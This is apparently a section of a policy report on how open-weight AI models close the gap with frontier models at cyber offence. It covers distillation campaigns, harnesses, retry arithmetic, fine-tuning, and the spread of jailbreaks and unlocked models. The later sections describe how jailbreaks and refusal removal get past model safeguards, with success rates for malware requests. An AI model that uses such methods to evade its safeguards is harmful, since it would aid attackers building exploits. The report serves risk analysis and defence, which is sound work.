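Developers may be running much larger versions of these experiments with the best closed models. Anthropic bars competitors from training on Claude's outputs in this way, and the *CTF-Dojo* researchers avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because of such restrictions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

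| Developer | Exchanges | Skills that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use and coordination of tools |

These numbers are large compared with those in the published experiments. If an exchange is one turn and a transcript has 40 turns, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make 3,750 transcripts, about eight times as many as *CTF-Dojo* used. MiniMax's would make 325,000. But Anthropic's list of targeted skills does not include hacking, so any effect on exploit building would have to come through coding and other general skills.

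Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and other signs, in some cases with help from industry partners. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would give a student model the intermediate steps as well as the conclusions. It also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which can help train a student model even if it never copies Claude's text.

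The White House backed the allegations on 23 April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. His memorandum says these groups combined networks of proxy accounts with jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Kratsios argued that distilled models don't fully match the originals' performance but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he also wrote that distillers can deliberately remove security protections. This ability matters less for open-weight models, because users can often remove their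 refusal training anyway.

The reported scale then grew. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic said such copying would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company had disrupted up to August. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that Anthropic accused seven developers, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), of distilling Claude. One Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

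OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By then, several US agencies had also named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

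DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that, as of June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation is a standard way to compress models.

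In September, China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

Distillation is a legitimate method when developers use it on their own models, as Anthropic agrees, but that does not answer Anthropic's specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave detailed counts and described how it traced the traffic, so large-scale copying probably happened. Its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on this copying is much less certain, because Anthropic can see what the accused competitors requested but not how much they used or how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also supports export controls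 on chips and has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai explains its own progress differently. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after a model first learns from large amounts of text. On ExploitGym, the number of flaws exploited within two hours rose from 29 to 105.

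*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, including some that rewarded it for finding flaws. The company needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it used agents to create them and sometimes to design the rewards. It checked that each automated grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai also split records of long attempts into shortened segments so that the model could learn from long tasks.

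This account is plausible, because *MiMo-V2.6* describes the same general approach and programs can check the results of much cyber work. But it does not rule out distillation. Training on a teacher's transcripts is also a form of post-training, and Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3. If the agents that built its workspaces or graded its answers ran on another company's model, that model would also have contributed to the training. Z.ai would have reason not to disclose this help, especially if it broke the other company's rules.

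### Can a student pass its teacher?

Published experiments suggest that a student model can outscore its teacher, so an open-weight model that beats its supposed teacher was not necessarily developed independently. In *CTF-Dojo*, the student scored 31.9% on 323 puzzles, higher than both of its teachers. It beat V3 by only about five puzzles, which could be chance, but it beat Qwen3-Coder by about 24.

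A student model can outperform its teacher because it trains only on the teacher's successes, so it can learn to do reliably what the teacher managed only sometimes. It can also combine several teachers' strengths with skills it already had. In *CyberForge*, the best Gemma student solved ten repair tasks that neither its teacher nor its own earlier version had solved. Further practice can improve the student even more.

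*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) uses a private hacking test to challenge the White House's claim that distilled models are inferior. The test has ten scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic's team found in real systems, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model people alleged it had copied. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have learned the answers from a published benchmark.

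Ten scenarios are too few to rank models precisely, and Lebovic does not show that either model was distilled from Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat GLM-5.1. But the results weaken the idea that distilled models only look good on familiar tests. If GLM-5.1 did learn from Opus 4.6, something else must have helped it outperform that model, such as practice, other teachers or a selection of the best transcripts. Lebovic's result suggests that developers can train a model on a teacher's outputs and still have it surpass the teacher.

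### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of how open-weight developers caught up in general coding and agent skills, but a smaller part of how GLM-5.3 learned to build exploits. Z.ai could not simply have bought access to Mythos Preview and collected its attacks, although it could have used other closed models, such as GPT-5.5. Closed models' safeguards should have blocked many requests for exploits, leaving fewer examples to train on, though jailbreaks could have obtained some.

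The indirect route, through copied coding skills, is harder to assess. *Cyber-Zero* provides some evidence against it. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to solve software problems scored 12.7% on the hacking puzzles, compared with 23.2% for a similar general model. A smaller version scored zero, mostly because it no longer followed instructions properly. These results may reflect narrow training on small models more than the effect of learning to code. Z.ai trained a much larger model on far more varied tasks, and it improved at both coding and hacking.

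Distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with much less computing power, according to a Brookings Institution view cited by Just Security. The US has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security also cites. Close performance despite this gap makes it likely that copying helps to some extent, but better training methods could also be part of the explanation.

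The strongest evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with and without a stronger model's transcripts, and giving both versions the same number of practice attempts. *CyberForge* ran a small version of this test, and the stronger teacher accounted for just over half of the largest student's gain. A developer could run such a test for exploit building, or publish the model's scores after each stage of training, but outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

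A shared habit can be a clue that one model was trained on another's outputs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote and tested code in a single command in 51% of its turns. After training on its outputs, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma student did this in 55% of turns, up from 7%, while students of the other teacher showed no such change. Lbath and colleagues call the habit a fingerprint. If GLM-5.3 shared such a habit with a closed model, that would suggest copying, although both might have learned it from similar public data. It would still be unclear how much of the closed model's skill GLM-5.3 had gained.

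According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. If the ban held, comparing ByteDance's lag on private cyber tests with that of similar Chinese developers would give a rough measure of how much distillation helps. The comparison would have to allow for differences in staff, computing power and priorities, and one company would not be enough to settle the question.

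### Would blocking distillation lengthen the lag?

Blocking distillation completely would probably lengthen the cyber lag by weeks or a few months. If distillation accounts for a quarter of the rate at which open-weight developers catch up, blocking it would extend a five-month lag to 6.7 months. If it accounts for half, the lag would double to ten months. For exploit building, the lower share seems to fit the evidence better, because developers have many flaws to practise on and programs that can check the results.

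Mythos Preview is a partial test of this. It was withheld from the public, which blocks distillation more thoroughly than detecting suspicious accounts does. Z.ai still announced GLM-5.3 only 129 days later, at the short end of the usual lag of four to seven months. But Z.ai may have learned from other closed models, and the wait might have been shorter if anyone could have queried Mythos Preview.

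Nobody has blocked distillation completely. Anthropic has built systems to detect coordinated traffic, tightened checks on new accounts and shared information with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. But resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Detection is harder when resellers mix a distiller's requests with those of ordinary customers. Reported exchanges rose from 16 million in February to 151 million in one later campaign, which suggests that these measures had not stopped distillation, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

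Governments can increase the penalties for getting caught. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April, would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. That could have a larger effect because it would slow both distillation and practice, which also takes a lot of computing power, whereas account bans slow only distillation.

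These measures would probably delay smaller developers most. A company with little computing power gains more from buying a teacher's successful attempts than one that can generate millions of its own. But the first open-weight model to reach a new level usually comes from a large developer such as Z.ai or Moonshot. Once that model's weights are public, smaller developers can use it as their teacher, and no company can cut off their access.

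## How much can better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning add to a weaker model?

Better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning can make up for months of lag when a weaker model already succeeds occasionally and an attacker can check the result. They add little when the model gets stuck at the same point every time. A custom harness has roughly doubled or tripled some models' scores at finding flaws, while OpenAI's expensive fine-tuning of its own open-weight model barely improved the model's hacking ability.

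### Why a first test understates a model

Testers usually start with a simple harness, a few attempts and a limit on tokens. Anyone who wants a particular result can keep improving the harness, adding attempts and raising the token limit for months. The effect can be large even for a model that experts know well. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

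The token limit alone can hide much of a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, 80% of the time, the leading models can complete cyber tasks that would take a person roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI had measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the lower limit, and at that rate the difference equals about 13 months of progress. Low limits cut off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

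This gap between first and best results is part of the delay in a technique's spread. Suppose an open-weight model first repeats an attack three months after the model's release, because someone has built a better harness. The model's parameters have not changed, so a skilled attacker could have built that harness and repeated the attack on the first day. The delay affected only people who had to wait for someone else to build the harness.

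A weaker model may gain less than a leading one from more tokens and turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular raised their limits to 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns. Older models improved somewhat, but models from November 2025 kept improving for longer. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

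Raising the token limit equally for both models can therefore widen the gap between them. In AISI's trend for models from the past year, the length of tasks that models can manage grows about 60% faster at a limit of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that length doubles every 4.7 months at the low limit, it doubles every 2.9 months at the high one. A model five months behind the leader would then manage tasks about half as long as the leader's at the low limit, but less than a third as long at the high one.

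### Better harnesses

*We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, shows how much a harness can add. Semgrep had models search open-source applications for a common flaw in which a program shows a user a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The models' F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of reported flaws that are real and recall *R* is the share of real flaws that the model reports. Because the score includes precision, a model can't score well by flagging everything.

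Semgrep's own harness lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them. The general-purpose harnesses gave models the code, a search strategy and some advice on what the flaw looks like.

| Model | General-purpose harness | Semgrep's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | Not tested |

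The custom harness added 41 points for GPT-5.5 and about 25 for Opus 4.8, whose lower score also includes some use of Opus 4.7. Without the harness, the best and worst models tested were only 22 points apart. GLM-5.2 found flaws for about $0.17 each, but Semgrep did not run it in the custom harness, so the tests did not measure how much an open-weight model gains from one.

GLM-5.2's first place among the models tested without the harness is weak evidence that it had caught up. The test covered one kind of flaw in one data set, with one run. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Opus 4.6 here, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. Semgrep also has a commercial reason to emphasize the harness's benefits, though that can't explain gains as large as those in the table.

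Part of the gain probably comes from narrowing the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes eight tests per model on the old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time when given the whole file. When given one function at a time, it picked the right function in seven tests but fully explained the flaw in only one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did about as well on single functions. A harness can split a program into functions automatically, but it then has to handle the false alarms from all the other functions.

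Niels Provos, a security researcher, built a harness that does this kind of search from start to finish. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Provos reports using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to replicate findings like those credited to frontier models and to discover new zero-days. He already knew that such old flaws existed, which was an advantage in replicating the findings but not in discovering the new ones. The harness uses Provos's open-source IronCurtain framework, which others can build on.

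Even a small model can benefit. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a Qwen model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time and ran entirely on a laptop. On two applications, it produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 each did. The findings could still differ greatly in quality, however, and SRLabs found that local models worked best alongside a frontier model in the cloud.

All of these tests concern finding flaws, a task that a harness can divide into many small searches. Building an exploit is harder to divide because each stage depends on the one before. A harness may therefore help less with exploits, although it can still keep notes, save partial results and stop a model from giving up early.

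Stronger models benefit from better harnesses too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks in a test by the software company Graphistry, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a comparison of 33 harnesses in which models' scores changed but their ranking stayed stable. A better harness that everyone uses may therefore leave the capability lag unchanged. It can still shorten the reproduction lag, because the date of the frontier model's first demonstration is already fixed.

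### More attempts

Suppose a model succeeds on each try with probability *p*, independently of its other tries. The chance that it fails all *k* tries is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Open-weight models can be cheap enough to run many times on the same task. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, about 45 attempts by V4-Pro cost as much as one by Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro has a 2% chance of solving a harder task on each attempt, it has about a 60% chance of solving it at least once in 45 attempts (1 − 0.98^45).

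| Chance per try | 10 tries ($2.80) | 45 tries ($12.60) | 1,000 tries ($280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same formula shows how a test can miss an ability. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row 82% of the time, so a tester who stops at ten attempts will usually conclude that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes a few more attempts may get it to succeed.

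Making many attempts with a weaker model does not necessarily save money. Irregular suggests judging a model by its cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $0.28 per attempt and a 2% success rate, V4-Pro costs $14 per success, slightly more than Opus 4.5 would if it always succeeded. V4-Pro would have to succeed more than 2.2% of the time to be cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so if Opus 4.6 always succeeded, GLM-5.2 would have to succeed more than 40% of the time to be cheaper per success. An attacker might still pay extra for an open-weight model because its developer cannot monitor what it does.

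The cost figures come from tasks that are easy for both models. Failed attempts on hard tasks may cost much more, since an agent that is failing often continues until it reaches its limit. AISI and Irregular found that as this limit rises, the cost per success falls at first, then rises again as hopeless attempts use more tokens. AISI also based its figures on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

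### When more attempts stop helping

The formula overstates the benefit of more attempts if a model keeps making the same mistake. An average success rate of 2% could mean that a model has a 2% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest. In the second case, its success rate stays at 2% even with a thousand attempts at each task.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, allow for this by replacing *k* with *k*^*α*, where *α* is a number fitted to the results. If *α* is 1, the tries are independent. If it is 0.5, 45 tries count as fewer than seven independent ones, and a 2% chance of success per try rises to only 13%. They used this formula to estimate that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking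 puzzles.

An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. This is easy when an exploit must read a secret file and much harder when a model only reports that some code looks faulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this knowledge helps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they did not.

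Some targets don't allow many tries. A company's network, for example, may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. If each try has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, an attacker has a 10% chance of making 45 tries unnoticed.

Results from AISI's cyber range show how little cheap extra attempts can help on a long attack. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so 71 V4-Pro runs cost about as much as one Opus 4.5 run. Yet on average V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it ran out of tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32. More runs will not complete the attack if every run stops at the same obstacle.

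Saving progress can help more than starting again. If an attack has ten hard steps and a model gets each one right half the time, a complete run succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 45 runs give a 4% chance of success. If the harness can save the model's position and let it try each step up to five times, the chance is 73%, with no more than 50 tries at single steps. Consistent with this, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a token budget among several short attempts helped least on tasks where the model had to build on its earlier work.

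However, a harness cannot save the state of a live network. Better notes might help GLM-5.2 if it stalled because it lost track of a long plan, but not if it lacked the skill for the next step.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add skill, but how much depends on what the developer has already done. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could achieve with eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that solved 58% of 36 high-school-level hacking puzzles on the first try. The attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no outside help.

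The best success rate was at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40% over that starting point. Most of the gain did not come from fine-tuning. The most effective method let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again, which worked better than simply repeating the task. However, the comparison favours such methods because it counts success over several tries, while the starting score is for a single try.

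Fine-tuning helped even with very little data. After five training passes through 33 of its own successful transcripts, the model did better on new puzzles, however many tries it had. After ten passes, its attempts were more alike, and it succeeded more often on the first try at the practice puzzles but less often when it had many tries. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the benefit of repeated attempts.

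An attacker who gets only one chance can't use the methods that need little computing power but rely on retries. They can only train the model or improve its harness beforehand on a copy of the target. Wei and colleagues found that these two approaches take more computing power, so eight hours produced a smaller improvement.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues used the company's best reinforcement learning methods to make the model as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and perhaps a seven-figure computing budget. They gave the model a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five small cyber ranges.

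The trained model did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but within the margin of error. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model from about four months earlier. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on transcripts from a precursor of o3 and having the model choose among several possible commands at each step. None of these changes raised scores by more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that even the worst-case version did not reach the company's "High" risk level for cyber.

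Removing gpt-oss's refusals added nothing because it had never refused the hacking tasks. Web access also added little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising idea. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on hacking puzzles did not fix those problems.

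That probably explains much of the difference from other experiments. Zhuo and colleagues improved Qwen3-32B by about half with only 486 transcripts, but that model had much more left to learn about working as an agent. OpenAI's result also has limits. The company was deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simple harness and did not train on real zero-days. An attacker with better practice tasks might have achieved more. Z.ai later more than tripled the number of flaws its model exploited on ExploitGym without changing the base model, so large-scale post-training can add the skill. But that was a developer's work on a new release, well beyond what most attackers could do.

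### Measuring the gains in training compute

A 25-point gain on one test is hard to compare with a 40% gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such gains as equivalent increases in training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an added tool or harness as a model trained with compute *C*′ would without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the addition improves performance as much as using five times the training compute would.

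Davidson and colleagues calculated this gain from other researchers' results. Most of the additions they studied had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, one agent harness with a gain of more than 10 on programming problems made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

Newer estimates are similar in size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that teaching models to reason before answering improved results on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Leading open-weight models already reason this way, so attackers can no longer add that gain themselves. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute to run a model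 is equivalent to using about five times (10^0.7) as much to train it. It warns against relying on the rule too heavily, since the benefit depends on the task.

If the training compute needed for a given ability halves every *H* months, such a gain of *G* times equals *H* × log₂ *G* months of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts *H* at about two months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates of six to eight months. A fivefold gain would equal about 5 months of progress on the first estimate and 14 to 19 months on the others.

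These figures probably overstate how much of a lag disappears, because they count only improvements in method. Frontier developers also spend more on training each year, so they make the same progress in less time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so one multiplier does not fit every model. None of the estimates above comes from hacking tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that agent harnesses have become much more complex since Davidson's study, so its harness figures are a rough guide at best.

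### How much of a lag can elicitation remove?

Better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning could plausibly remove most of a four-to-seven-month lag on short tasks that an attacker can retry and check. With the length of tasks that models can handle doubling every 4.7 months, such a lag means the leading model handles tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the weaker one does. In AISI's tests, raising the token limit of one recent frontier model increased the length of tasks it could handle sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A threefold gain would let a weaker model match the leader's result in a standard test, though not what the leader could do with the same extra effort.

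Most people who can get that much out of a model are experts. Uren (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using open-weight models that trail the frontier to find flaws, but that attackers cannot simply ask such models to run a whole campaign. A published harness lets other people reuse some of that expertise, so the delay for less skilled users depends partly on when someone publishes one.

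Elicitation seems to produce complete exploits only when a model is already close to building them. Kimi K3 built none on *ExploitBench* in July, and GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox after Epoch AI had spent more than $100,000 on the research. A similar effort with Kimi K3 would show whether more spending could have made such an attack possible sooner. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome after about as much again was spent, so a large budget did not make up for whatever the model or its harness lacked.

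Elicitation can help least in long attacks on live networks, because the attacker can't restart the target or keep making mistakes that defenders could detect. A better model helps by raising the chance of success on each try. If that chance rises from 2% to 30%, the average number of tries needed falls from 50 to just over three, which an attacker might manage before anyone notices.

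## How fast do jailbreaks and unlocked models spread?

A published jailbreak can spread as fast as people copy text, but the developer of a closed model can stop it from working. Nobody can disable an unlocked model, which is an open-weight model whose refusal training someone has removed. Unlocked copies of GLM-5.3 were online within about 33 days of Z.ai publishing its weights. Attackers who want exploits may not need an unlocked copy, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks in a US government test.

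### Borrowing the frontier model

Anyone with a working jailbreak can use the frontier model itself, so they don't need better harnesses or extra attempts to get more out of a weak model. Their capability lag is zero until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The developer can change the filters or the model on its own servers, and the change reaches every customer at once. How well this protects the public depends on how quickly the developer reacts and how soon someone finds another jailbreak. If each public jailbreak works for *D* days on average, and the next one appears *U* days after the developer closes the last, then a public jailbreak works for a share *D*/(*D* + *U*) of the time. With invented values of 7 days for *D* and 21 days for *U*, that share is 25%. If new jailbreaks took three times as long to appear, it would fall to 10%. If the developer instead closed each one within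 a day, it would fall to about 5%.

Even a short-lived jailbreak can do lasting damage. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took just under an hour to build its first Firefox exploit. An exploit built through a jailbreak keeps working until the target installs a fix, even if the model's developer blocks the jailbreak the same day.

An unlocked model starts out months behind the frontier, but it stays unlocked because its developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer.

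### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

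Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similar texts, which they call communities. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and appeared on two sources, posted by two accounts, while the 11 larger groups lasted 208 days and appeared on seven sources, posted by 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that users shared and varied the prompts that worked, while the others soon disappeared.

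New jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because users had asked one another not to share them publicly. Copying a prompt takes seconds, so these delays mostly depended on when people noticed a jailbreak and whether they chose to share it.

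A prompt can stay online long after it stops working. The researchers therefore tested 55 prompts from the larger groups on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using questions that broke the company's rules. The prompts got an answer 69% of the time on the version from 1 March 2023, 67% on the one from 13 June and 10% on the one from 6 November. The November version also refused harmless questions when they came with the old prompts, so OpenAI had probably added a defence against the prompts themselves. The defence was fragile, since altering the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 48% back to 86%.

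*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes another possible measure, the votes on a jailbreak-sharing site. Users voted for prompts that worked and could change their votes later, so the totals roughly showed how well each prompt worked over time. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of 2026 models, and the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how long a public jailbreak works now.

### Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

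In 2023, the best jailbreaks worked on almost any model, but the average one did not. Shen and colleagues tried the same 55 prompts, which people had originally written for ChatGPT, on six models. The results for questions about creating malware were:

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 57% | 100% |
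| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52% | 54% | 96% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 47% | 59% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 47% | 65% | 96% |
| Dolly | 87% | 88% | 96% |

The average prompt raised GPT-4's rate by 50 points but PaLM 2's by only two. The last column matters more for an attacker who can try many prompts. It overstates what someone with a single prompt could expect, because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the results. Dolly's figures are weak evidence about transfer, since that model answered most of the questions even without a jailbreak.

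Attacks on weakly defended models may now transfer much less successfully to well-defended ones. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, but none of them succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result does not rule out transfer from well-defended models to weakly defended ones.

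### How much harder have jailbreaks become?

AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

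Most harmful requests had weaker protection than those involving biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguard strength depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put in, and more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.

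By spring 2026, AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious cyber request tested, including those that had the model work as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Other developers' safeguards may be weaker. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

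Expert hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, but only one person has to find it. If a thousand people copy a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the work comes to about 25 seconds per person. Developers can also find widely shared jailbreaks by reading the same forums, so one that a small group keeps secret will probably last longer. Expert hours may also become a worse measure as jailbreaking is automated. AISI announced in February 2026 that an automated technique could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

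Closing a jailbreak can also cut off legitimate users. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and its publicly available model, Fable 5, because of a jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was. After about two weeks, the government allowed roughly 100 vetted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline longer.

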